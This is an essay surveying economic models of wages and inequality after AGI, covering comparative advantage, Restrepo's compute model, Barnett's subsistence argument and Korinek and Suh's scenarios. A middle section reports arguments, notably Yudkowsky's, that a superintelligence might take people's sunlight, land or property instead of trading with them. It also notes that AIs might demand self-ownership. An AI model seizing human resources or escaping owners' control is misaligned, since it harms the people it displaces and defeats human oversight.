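Restrepo explains why AI would not necessarily leave some kinds of work to people, though people often take comparative advantage to mean that it would. If AI wrote all the reports and people did all the repairs, the number of reports would keep growing as compute expanded, while the number of repairs would stay the same. If the economy needed both to grow, it would make no sense to keep adding only reports, so AI would start doing repairs too.

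Ricardo's theory allows for this. In the two-country, two-good version, at least one country specialises, but the other need not. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its opportunity costs set their relative price. In the example of the reports and repairs, the AI plays the part of the large country, so the price of a repair settles at five reports, the number the AI gives up to do one repair.

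When a small partner trades with a much larger one, the small partner gets the whole gain. By doing the repair, the person earns five reports an hour instead of one. The AI's owner gains nothing, because the AI could have done the repair itself by giving up the same five reports. But the person's wage cannot rise above five reports an hour, even if the AI's owners add machines and become a thousand times richer.

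Ricardo noticed that his result depended on where people invested. If English capital and labour could move freely, he wrote, it would be better for English capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make both the cloth and the wine in Portugal. He thought capital and labour stayed in England because people distrust foreign governments and dislike leaving home. Investors today have little reason to be so attached to businesses that employ people. They can sell shares in a repair firm and buy shares in a data centre the same afternoon. An English weaver could have followed the work to Portugal, but moving would not make a human repairer twenty times faster.

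### The cost of working with people

The example also assumes that hiring a person takes none of the AI's time. When she spends an hour on a repair, she saves the AI three minutes. If the AI needs four minutes to explain the job and check the result, its owner is better off without her, even if she works for nothing. Cheaper AI time does not change this, because it reduces the cost of supervising her and the value of her work in the same proportion. If AI became ten times faster at repairs, an hour of her work would save it only 18 seconds.

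*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* makes a similar point about the time it takes to find a worker, agree a price and describe the task. It adds that a surgeon or driver who is less reliable than a machine may do damage that a lower wage cannot make up for, as an unreliable worker can in the O-ring model.

This view faces another difficulty when a job consists of several steps in sequence. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), it can be cheapest to give AI a step at which people have the comparative advantage, depending on the steps before and after it. For example, if AI already writes the first part of a document and formats the last, letting it do the middle as well may be cheaper than passing the work to a person and back. With the right neighbouring steps, this holds however large the person's advantage is on her own step.

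People would also have to move to different work as their comparative advantage shifted, which Smith concedes would be hard. He imagines AI taking over medicine and medical schools declining, then AI becoming so valuable elsewhere ten years later that hospitals want human doctors again.

People could still work for one another even if AI firms found it too much trouble to hire them. They could repair each other's houses and grow each other's food, much as they do now. They would need land, energy and tools, and would have to be able to keep them.

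### Whether a superintelligence would trade or take

Ricardo's theory shows that a country does at least as well by trading as by being left alone. It does not compare trade with conquest, and Portugal might do better still by conquering England. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* concludes that the theory applies only to parties who own themselves and can refuse to trade. A dictator who ruled both countries would still put each to its most productive use, but he could keep all the gains, and the English might be worse off than before.

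An AI can gain far more by taking a person's resources than by trading with her. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If she makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, she gets twice as many hamburgers as she could have made with the same energy, and the AI saves 10 joules. But if the AI took her 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos and would gain a thousand times as much as it did from the trade.

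Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big* (2024) applies this reasoning to the whole planet, in reply to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up the same fraction of that light as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that is no reason to expect him to give it to you, and the same applies to a superintelligence and the Earth's sunlight.

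You can't sell someone a biscuit for a high price if he can buy the same biscuit for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence with no concern for people would leave them their sunlight in exchange for work only if the work was worth more to it than what it could do with the light itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if that were so. He compares this to the European settlement of the Americas, where Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. Settlers traded with Native Americans on a large scale, notably in furs, but still took their land.

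Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that trade alone would keep people safe, but it does not show that a superintelligence would take everything. He assumes that it would place no value on people, and believes that nobody yet knows how to make it value them. He also assumes that it could take what it wanted without losing much in the fight. If it did care about people, protecting them would take few resources. He calculates that human bodies need about 800 gigawatts in total, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

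### Whether property rights would hold

A superintelligence might also respect people's property because it relied on property rights itself. Guive Assadi makes this case in *The case for AI property rights* and in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He imagines many AIs that own things and trade with one another under the existing legal system. If they joined together to rob people, they would undermine a system that was very valuable to them. An AI would also have reason to worry that newer systems might one day treat it as it had treated people.

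This argument has an advantage over Smith's because it could protect people who have nothing left to sell. Pensioners keep their houses after they stop working, partly because younger people expect to grow old. Under such a system, someone with savings or land could live well on a wage of 5 cents.

Assadi recognises that AIs might not settle on this rule. One system might become so powerful that it had nobody to trade with and no use for property law, or AIs might protect only those able to coordinate at a superhuman level, or only other AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this last rule as quite likely. People have enforced property rights among themselves for centuries without extending them to the dodo, and have often denied them to people from other cultures. The American South had courts,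 contracts and secure land titles while it held millions of people in slavery. Fear of being next did not prevent this, because slaveholders had little reason to expect to be enslaved themselves. An AI that expected to become obsolete would have more reason to worry, so Assadi's argument is stronger if new systems keep overtaking old ones and no firm line divides AIs from everyone else.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose strengthening the incentive for peace by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. In their game-theoretic model, people and AIs are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by disabling it, although both would be better off at peace. With these rights, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

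Their loss would depend on how much the trades are worth. In the example of the reports and repairs, an hour of human work creates a gain of at most four reports for the two sides to share, which is 1/25 of what an AI produces in an hour. If AI became ten times better at both tasks, the gain would be 1/250 of its hourly output. Trade would therefore give a superintelligence less reason to avoid conflict as it improved, and people would have to rely on what else the AI would lose in a conflict, or on its values.

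In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether today's property law could survive. He is responding to Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell, who predict that once AI and robots can replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys human owners under the property laws of 2025, and thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. Mowshowitz agrees about the law in *Dos Capital*, a response to the same prediction, and complains that people keep assuming humans will remain useful enough for comparative advantage to save them.

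Thompson's objection also applies to Smith, who assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. One of his worries is that AIs might demand ownership of themselves. But property law could also change in people's favour. Thompson expects that people's ideas about ownership would shift considerably if AI brought abundance. If a country gave every citizen a share of its data centres, a 5-cent wage would be much less of a threat to them.

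## The view that wages settle at the cost of the computing that replaces a worker

The repairer who traded with AI earned the price of five reports an hour, so what she could buy depended on the value of AI time. Restrepo works out that value from a model of the whole economy. He concludes that employers would pay for human work even where machines can do every job, because human work frees compute for other uses. In the basic version of the model, the wage settles at or below the value of the compute saved and stays there however rich the economy becomes.

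### An equation for work

The model starts from the amount of each kind of work that gets done:

X = L + Q / α

X is the quantity of one kind of work, such as bookkeeping. L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the compute, and α is the compute a machine needs to do as much as one person. If α is 50, a firm can get ten people's worth of bookkeeping from ten bookkeepers, from 500 units of compute, or from four bookkeepers and 300 units. The economy combines all kinds of work into output with constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

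Restrepo then adds two premises. The first is that AGI arrives, which makes α finite for every kind of work (α is infinite for work that machines can't do). The second is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound over time. Compute here includes the energy that runs the machines, so the equation also covers physical work.

The first premise also covers work valued for its human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and devotes its full capacity to one person. It might cost far too much to run, but he doubts that anyone with access to it would insist on a human. In his model, such work has a very high α, and whether machines ever do it depends on what else the compute could produce.

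That depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only when the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's suggested examples are growing food, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if output can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and, probably, academic economics.

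Benzell and Fradkin explain that the word "bottleneck" confused people at the conference where the paper was presented, who took it to mean a small step that holds up a process, such as a human typing in a bank account number. In Benzell's translation, work is a bottleneck if the elasticity of substitution between it and other work is 1 or less, and supplementary if the elasticity is higher. By that test, all work in the weak-links economy of Jones and Tonetti is a bottleneck, because the elasticity there is below 1.

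Bottleneck work has to keep growing but the number of human hours doesn't grow, so machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. Supplementary work may stay with people. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a forecast, but Restrepo himself calls it an intriguing possibility that much of today's work may never be automated.

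### Why compute and labour add up

Imagine an economy of 100 people that makes only garden sheds. Each shed takes a day of designing and a day of building, and everyone can do both. Without AI, 50 people design and 50 build. They make 50 sheds a day, and each person earns half a shed.

Now suppose machines can do both jobs, using 2 units of compute for a day's designing and 8 for a day's building. A shed made entirely by machine takes 10 units, so once machines do some of both jobs, a unit of compute is worth a tenth of a shed. A person who builds for a day saves 8 units, enough to make 0.8 of another shed, and competition between employers brings her pay to that amount. She would save only 2 units by designing, so everyone builds.

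| Compute available per day | Sheds made | Total pay, in sheds | Labour share | A day's pay, in sheds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 units | 180 | 80 | 44% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 units | 1,080 | 80 | 7% | 0.8 |
| 100,000 units | 10,080 | 80 | 0.8% | 0.8 |

Restrepo proves that output takes the same form under any production function with constant returns. If all work is a bottleneck and workers are alike, output becomes

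Y = A × (Q + C × H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the number of workers, C is the compute it would take to replace one of them in the most compute-hungry job she can do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The wage is A × C, which in the shed economy is 0.1 × 8.

Before AGI, compute and labour raise each other's value, since a computer that designs sheds gives people more sheds to build. Once machines can also build, they can produce sheds without human labour, and total output is the sum of what people and machines make. Another 1,000 units of compute then yields another 100 sheds, but a builder still adds only 0.8 sheds.

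Like the repairer, she would earn the same if AI improved equally at both jobs, but labour's share would fall because the same chips would make more sheds. If AI improved only at building, and needed 2 units instead of 8, a shed would take 4 units and she would earn half a shed, as she did before AI.

Supplementary work pays no better. Suppose some people can only carve ornaments for sheds, and a machine would need 10 units of compute, worth one shed, to match a day's carving. If carvers earned more than a shed a day, their customers would use machines instead. Restrepo adds that when such work isn't automated, it is because enough people already do it to keep its price below the cost of the compute.

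Wages could still rise if machines also did research. In a second version of the model, compute also improves technology, which multiplies everything the economy makes, including what people make. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Output grows at the sum of the two rates. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10% and output by 30%. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages also grow by 10% a year, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

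Both versions assume that employing a person uses none of the machines' resources. Fradkin doubts this and suspects that a human in an automated chip factory would get in the way. As with the repairer, the cost of supervising a shed builder would come out of her pay. If supervising her took 2 units of compute a day, she would earn 0.6 of a shed instead of 0.8.

### How small labour's share could become

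Restrepo's formula also limits labour's share of income. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, the share can be no larger than

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount it would take to replace everyone's work. As a rough measure he uses estimates of the computing power of the brain, which range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Taking the low figure, the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers amount to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations a second. When machines match that total, labour receives at most half of all income. When they have ten times as much, it receives at most 9%, and when they have a hundred times as much, about 1%. If half of all workers then stayed at home, output would fall by only about 0.5%. This is what Restrepo means by his title, *We Won't be Missed*.

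The world's AI chips are still far from that total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts them at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second, so the human total is about 2,300 times larger. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the human total in about seven years and be a hundred times larger about four years later.

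The brain estimates are very uncertain, but this changes the date when machines catch up by only a few years. According to a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match a brain's performance on tasks. With that figure, machines would catch up about two years sooner, and with Restrepo's highest figure about four years later. A bigger uncertainty is whether AI needs as much compute as a brain to do the same job, since today's systems work quite differently. The formula also doesn't apply before AGI exists, because chips that can't do people's jobs don't cap their pay, however many chips there are.

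Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make labour's share too small to measure. Lichtenberg compares this with 10¹⁸ operations a second, which he gives as the power of all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper that is the high estimate for a single brain. If it were the figure for all of humanity, today's chips would already have more than ten thousand times humanity's computing power.

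### The zone without AGI

Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. He reasons that people could always set up a zone without AGI and live as they did before.

In the shed economy, two people could leave and make a shed a day, with one designing and the other building. Neither would work for the machines' owners for less than half a shed a day. More generally, suppose 1% of all workers, with the usual mix of skills, move to such a zone. With constant returns, they produce 1% of what everyone produced before AGI. In a competitive market, the rest of the economy loses output equal to their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they earned outside it, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move can't raise the total. Their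 wages must therefore be at least what they were before AGI.

The result applies to workers as a group, but some of them could lose heavily. If the 100 people were 50 designers who couldn't build and 50 builders who couldn't design, the designers would earn 0.2 of a shed each and the builders 0.8. Total pay would be 50 sheds, the same as before AI.

Restrepo's argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If sheds also need land and timber, the people in the zone have to compete for them with the machines' owners, who may be able to pay far more. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents combined would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. But many people own no land, and tenants would lose from higher rents.

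Benzell and Fradkin don't think the zone would work. Fradkin calls the argument ridiculous. Benzell compares it to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, and points out that a powerful AI might take the wood first. He also thinks investment in tools for humans could stop. People are productive today partly because others build tools for them, and nobody would do that if equipping AI paid better.

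Even so, both expect average real wages to be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Benzell puts the chance at about 70% and Fradkin at about 80%. Benzell is more than 90% sure that labour's share will fall a long way, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He gives less than a 10% chance that it will be under 1% by then, because he expects some work to remain human by definition, such as the priest's role in a Jewish ceremony where parents redeem a firstborn son for five silver coins.

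### Gradual and sudden paths to the same wage

How pay changes along the way depends on whether algorithms or chips are in short supply. Suppose the shed economy has plenty of compute, and someone invents an algorithm for designing but not for building. Machines do all the designing, and all 100 people build, making 100 sheds a day. Each builder earns one shed a day, because only builders are scarce. When someone then invents the building algorithm, pay immediately drops from 1 shed to 0.8, even though the economy makes more sheds than ever.

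If both algorithms exist from the start but compute is scarce, machines take over designing first because it needs less compute. As chips accumulate, pay rises from 0.5 to 0.8 of a shed and goes no higher, so workers don't get a windfall that they later lose.

Restrepo proves more general versions of both results for the case where all work is a bottleneck. When compute is the constraint, total wages rise throughout. Pay in an occupation may fall for a while as machines take over its easier tasks, but the workers can move gradually to the tasks that remain. When algorithms are the constraint, pay can jump up or down each time a new algorithm arrives. Automating the last task in an occupation always cuts pay, because the workers lose their scarcity value and have no other task to move to.

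Lichtenberg sees the beginnings of the second pattern in America's building trades. Construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than those on other projects, and some electricians earn $260,000. The comparison is loose, since these premiums come from a building boom and would shrink when it ended, whether or not robots could do the work. But if Restrepo is right, high pay in the last occupations to resist automation would be a poor guide to what those jobs will eventually pay.

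### Doubts about the assumptions

The most detailed criticism comes from the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discussed the paper at the conference. In *Discussion*, they accept that the model describes a possible future but question whether workers would gain from it.

Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, whereas workers today already use computers and earn more because of them. In the shed economy, a builder who earned 0.5 of a shed before AI and 0.8 after full automation has gained. But if machines were already doing the designing, she was earning a whole shed, and full automation cuts her pay by a fifth. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that markets would keep paying workers their marginal product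 if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

Another objection concerns work that no amount of compute can replace. Sport is valuable because people struggle and achieve something, so it is hard to say what the machine equivalent of an athlete would be. Thompson and colleagues don't think this undermines Restrepo's conclusions about growth, because the economy can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks. The objection matters more for pay, because if α is infinite for athletes, the cost of compute doesn't limit their wages, which would depend instead on how much people wanted to watch them.

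Constant returns are a strong assumption too. Rare minerals could hold back growth even if machines did all the work. Restrepo's production function also turns work directly into consumer welfare, which leaves out how people's wants change as they get richer and spend more of their income on health care, entertainment and education. That change wouldn't raise wages by itself, since under Restrepo's premises machines could provide those services as well. People may also value work for its own sake, and full automation could deprive them of it.

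Finally, Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% between 1994 and 2003 to 4% between 2015 and 2018. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If efficiency stopped improving, doubling compute would double its cost, and machines might never become cheap enough to take over the more difficult work. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

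Some of this evidence is already out of date. One example offered to show that more compute can bring little progress was the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, which was 16%, against 62% for the average person. Later models have scored far above 16%. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling by much more than half each year. Slower growth in compute would only delay Restrepo's result, unless growth stopped altogether.

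*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is people's ability to check what AI has done. If AI agents multiply faster than humans can verify their work, the economy fills up with output that looks useful but isn't. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that AGI can do all work, including checking. But a system that can't be trusted to do a job may not be trusted to check it either, and people who could catch its mistakes might then earn far more than the cost of the compute needed to imitate them.

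### Who would receive the rest

In Restrepo's model, the income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of compute. He suggests that governments could share it out through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, as some countries treat land or oil. The income goes to the same place in most models of full automation. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review this literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that automating all production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share of income.

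Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask what this would do to inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that fortunes tend to outgrow wages, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. They compare capital to water in a desert. The owners of a few oases can charge a high price, but if they all dig wells until the desert becomes a swamp, the price falls by more than the quantity rises and they end up poorer.

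Robots that don't need human hands would remove this check. Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in developed countries, would rise to 100%. Incomes would then be at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

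The wealth that mattered most in an automated economy would be even more concentrated. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and around half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is in housing, which is of little use for making robots. Company shares are a better claim on the machines' income, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95, compared with 0.63 for the most unequal country on record, South Africa in 2014. It could then keep rising as those who saved most pulled further ahead. They add that poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, importing equipment for people whose labour is underused.

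These predictions are about shares of income, and pay could still be good. In a later note to the essay, Trammell and Patel say that under full automation wages "may even be very high". Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's follow-up, compares people with Italians, who earn a small share of the world's income but still earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

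Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share is unlikely to reach zero. He notes that most studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1, which means that accumulating capital lowers capital's share. Trammell and Patel accept this evidence as proof that Piketty was wrong about the past, and themselves cite a review of 2,419 estimates. The two sides disagree about whether AI would raise the elasticity, though Albrecht finds it plausible that it would. No estimate from an economy in which every machine needed people can settle that question.

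His better argument is that an elasticity above 1 wouldn't guarantee that capital's share reached 100%. The share would rise, but it might stop at 70% or 80%. To reach 100%, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour for ever. People would keep investing only if each new machine earned enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress raises the return they need, because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware lost 30% of its value each year and savers wanted 3%, every new machine would have to earn at least 33% a year, however many there already were. Machines in Binder's automated economy might earn that much at first. Doubling in under two years implies a return of more than 40% a year after replacing worn-out equipment, though his figure leaves out obsolescence. It is much less certain that returns could stay so high indefinitely, particularly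 if land or energy ran short.

The difference between 80% and 100% matters a great deal to workers, because if labour's share stopped falling at 20%, the average wage would then rise in step with output per worker. Albrecht also goes too far in saying that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it, because they are perfect substitutes in Restrepo's equation and the shed builder still earns 0.8 of a shed.

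Trammell and Patel propose a steep, worldwide tax on capital, which Albrecht thinks would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax on the income from capital means investments must earn 10% before tax. Fewer investments earn that much, so workers have less equipment and wages fall. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad but not from saving less.

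This objection is serious while people and machines still need each other to be productive, but it no longer applies once machines can do everything. The shed builder earns the same whether the economy has 1,000 units of compute or 100,000, so a tax that slowed the growth of compute wouldn't lower her pay, and the revenue could raise her income. *Dos Capital* argues that in an economy this rich, a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort, if a government willing to share the money could still collect it.

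## The view that wages fall below what a person needs to live

The shed builder's pay holds steady only because Restrepo leaves land out of his model. If the supply of land is fixed, every extra machine leaves less of it for each worker. Pay could then keep falling, even below the subsistence wage, which is the least a person can live on.

For most of history, wages stayed close to what a person needs to live. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) attributes this to the scarcity of land. Before the Industrial Revolution, technology barely improved, and populations grew until an extra worker on the same land produced only enough to feed one more person. Then machines and technology began to grow faster than the population. Labour became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. If firms can manufacture AI workers and robots, labour will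 stop being scarce, and land, raw materials or energy may become the scarce input instead.

### Barnett's model

Matthew Barnett puts this argument into algebra in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour and K capital. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.6, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and workers receive 60% of all income. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

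w = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

AGI counts as labour here because it can do any job a person can. Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the wage falls by about 84% if AI makes the workforce a hundred times larger and capital doesn't grow. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage doesn't change. A second Earth with its own workers, factories and land would produce as much as the first, and its workers would earn the same.

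But nobody can copy land. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital's exponent drops to 0.3, the wage falls by 37% even when capital keeps pace with labour, unless technology improves by a factor of about 1.6.

| Growth in labour | Growth in capital | Exponent on land | Wage (before = 1) | Improvement in technology that would restore the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | None | 0 | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
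| 100 times | 100 times | 0 | 1 | None needed |
| 100 times | 100 times | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 times | 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 1 million times | 1 million times | 0.1 | 0.25 | 4 times |

Barnett thinks capital might well lag behind at first. Doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's computing power doubles every few years. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites an estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew even faster, by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025.

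Over a longer period, wages depend on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the limited supply of land. If labour and capital both doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7% a year to keep wages steady. In a later lecture, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek puts the rate since the Industrial Revolution at 1.5% to 2% a year. AI could speed up research, and Barnett thinks technology could plausibly stay ahead for many years, but not for ever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, each new AI would leave less land per worker and push wages down.

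In the pre-industrial economy, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. AIs don't need food, so a wage too low to feed a person wouldn't make their labour scarcer. In Barnett's model, wages could fall until they only just covered the energy an AI needs to do the same work, and that wage may be far less than a person needs to live.

### How far wages would have to fall

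If living standards have risen twentyfold since pre-industrial times, an average wage in a rich country would have to fall by about 95% to return to the pre-industrial level. If capital were fixed, it would take about 1,800 times as much labour to push wages down that far. If capital grew as fast as labour and only land were fixed, it would take ten trillion times as much of both. Even that would take only 43 years if labour and capital doubled every year.

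These figures compare pay with output in general, but people need food, and growing food takes land. In the model, workers always receive 60% of income and landowners 10%, so if the workforce grows a hundredfold on the same land, an hour's pay rents a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change this, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion.

Suppose the farmland that feeds one person rents for $100 a year and an hour's pay is $20. The rent then equals five hours' pay. With 400 times as much labour in the economy, it would equal 2,000 hours' pay, a full working year. This could happen long before wages, measured in output, fell by 95%. Technology would help only if it let people grow the same food on less land. In a lecture, Korinek makes a similar point about energy, which much food production needs, and expects wages to fall faster than energy prices.

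Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These odds are his own judgement, since the model contains no dates. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage things. The odds for 2045 seem to depend mainly on AI outpacing other equipment, because technology would have had little time to reach its limits.

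He is broadly optimistic that most people would live well on investments, state benefits or charity. In the example with land, rents rise about 63-fold when labour and capital grow a hundredfold, so anyone who owned land would do very well whatever their wage. He worries mainly that people could lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution and then be unable to earn a living.

### Replies to Barnett

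Critics object that AI is a tool and belongs in the formula as capital, where more of it would raise wages, just as pay rose even though looms and railways replaced a great many workers. But a power loom still needed someone to mind it, whereas an automatic telephone exchange did the operator's whole job. AI that could do every job would replace workers in every trade at once, as the exchange replaced operators. Until then, much of it will be more like the loom, and people may well earn more by managing teams of AI systems. Once AI can manage the teams too, the critics expect people to act as a kind of board of directors for the economy. Directors who own the company can live very comfortably, but their income would come from dividends rather than wages.

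Another objection is that an economy with no wages would have no customers. Korinek answers in a lecture that production doesn't depend on human demand. Machine-run firms could sell each other chips, steel and electricity in an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Korinek thinks nothing in economics rules this out, though he doesn't think people should want it.

The critics also find it absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the physical limits of technology, since it would be unimaginably rich. Feeding everyone would cost such a civilisation almost nothing, but somebody would still have to pay for the food, and people with nothing to sell would depend on that person's goodwill. The objection also does not apply to the next twenty years, when the danger comes from slow growth in equipment.

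### The race between automation and capital

Barnett's formula treats AI as able to do every job from the start. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how AI reaches that point. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can handle more complex tasks every year. New occupations offer no lasting protection from automation, because they recombine the same small tasks. The new job of "prompt engineering", for example, consisted of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it.

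The tasks are complements, as in the Jones and Tonetti model. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, σ between tasks is 0.2 and the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Working through their equations for different levels of automation gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
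| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

At first, automation shifts tasks from scarce workers to plentiful machines, and nearly all the gain goes to wages. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks that remain. Once machines can do ten of every eleven tasks, workers are no scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. The wage drops by 85% from its peak while output is still rising, and workers would have little warning because their pay had been rising for years.

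More capital postpones the drop. With a hundred units of capital per unit of labour, wages would stay above the return on capital until machines could do a hundred tasks in every 101. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With the settings of their main simulation, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages eventually grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share is shrinking by 9% a year. Beyond 9%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse.

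Accumulating capital can keep wages from collapsing only if some tasks always remain for people. If the most complex human tasks take no more computation than a human brain can supply, machines will eventually be able to do them all, and wages will collapse however much people save. If there is always a harder task, and the hard ones don't run out too quickly, wages can rise for ever. The brain is finite, which suggests that the complexity of human tasks has a limit. Superintelligence would pass any such limit, leaving people only the tasks they reserve for themselves by choice or by law.

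Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Share shrinks by 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| AGI in 20 years | None after year 20 | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after year 5 | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
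| A burst of automation | Many vanish quickly, but some always remain | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

By their equations, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of almost two-thirds. This "collapse" would still leave an average worker in a rich country well above subsistence. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on how productive capital would be in jobs that only people have done so far, and today's data can't show that.

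Adding a fixed input such as minerals makes the outcome worse for workers. If 10% of income goes to that input, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and by year 25 labour is no longer scarce. The return on new machines falls until people stop investing. At the same rates of saving and depreciation, the wage ends at 0.14 instead of 0.5. If research is automated, however, technology in the model improves so quickly that wages rise without limit, even as labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but don't combine them in one model.

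Wages would also diverge if people differ in how complex a task they can handle. A shrinking group at the top would earn more and more, while everyone the machines have overtaken would earn only the return on capital.

A government could slow automation so that capital accumulation outpaces it. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would start slowing automation in year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced.

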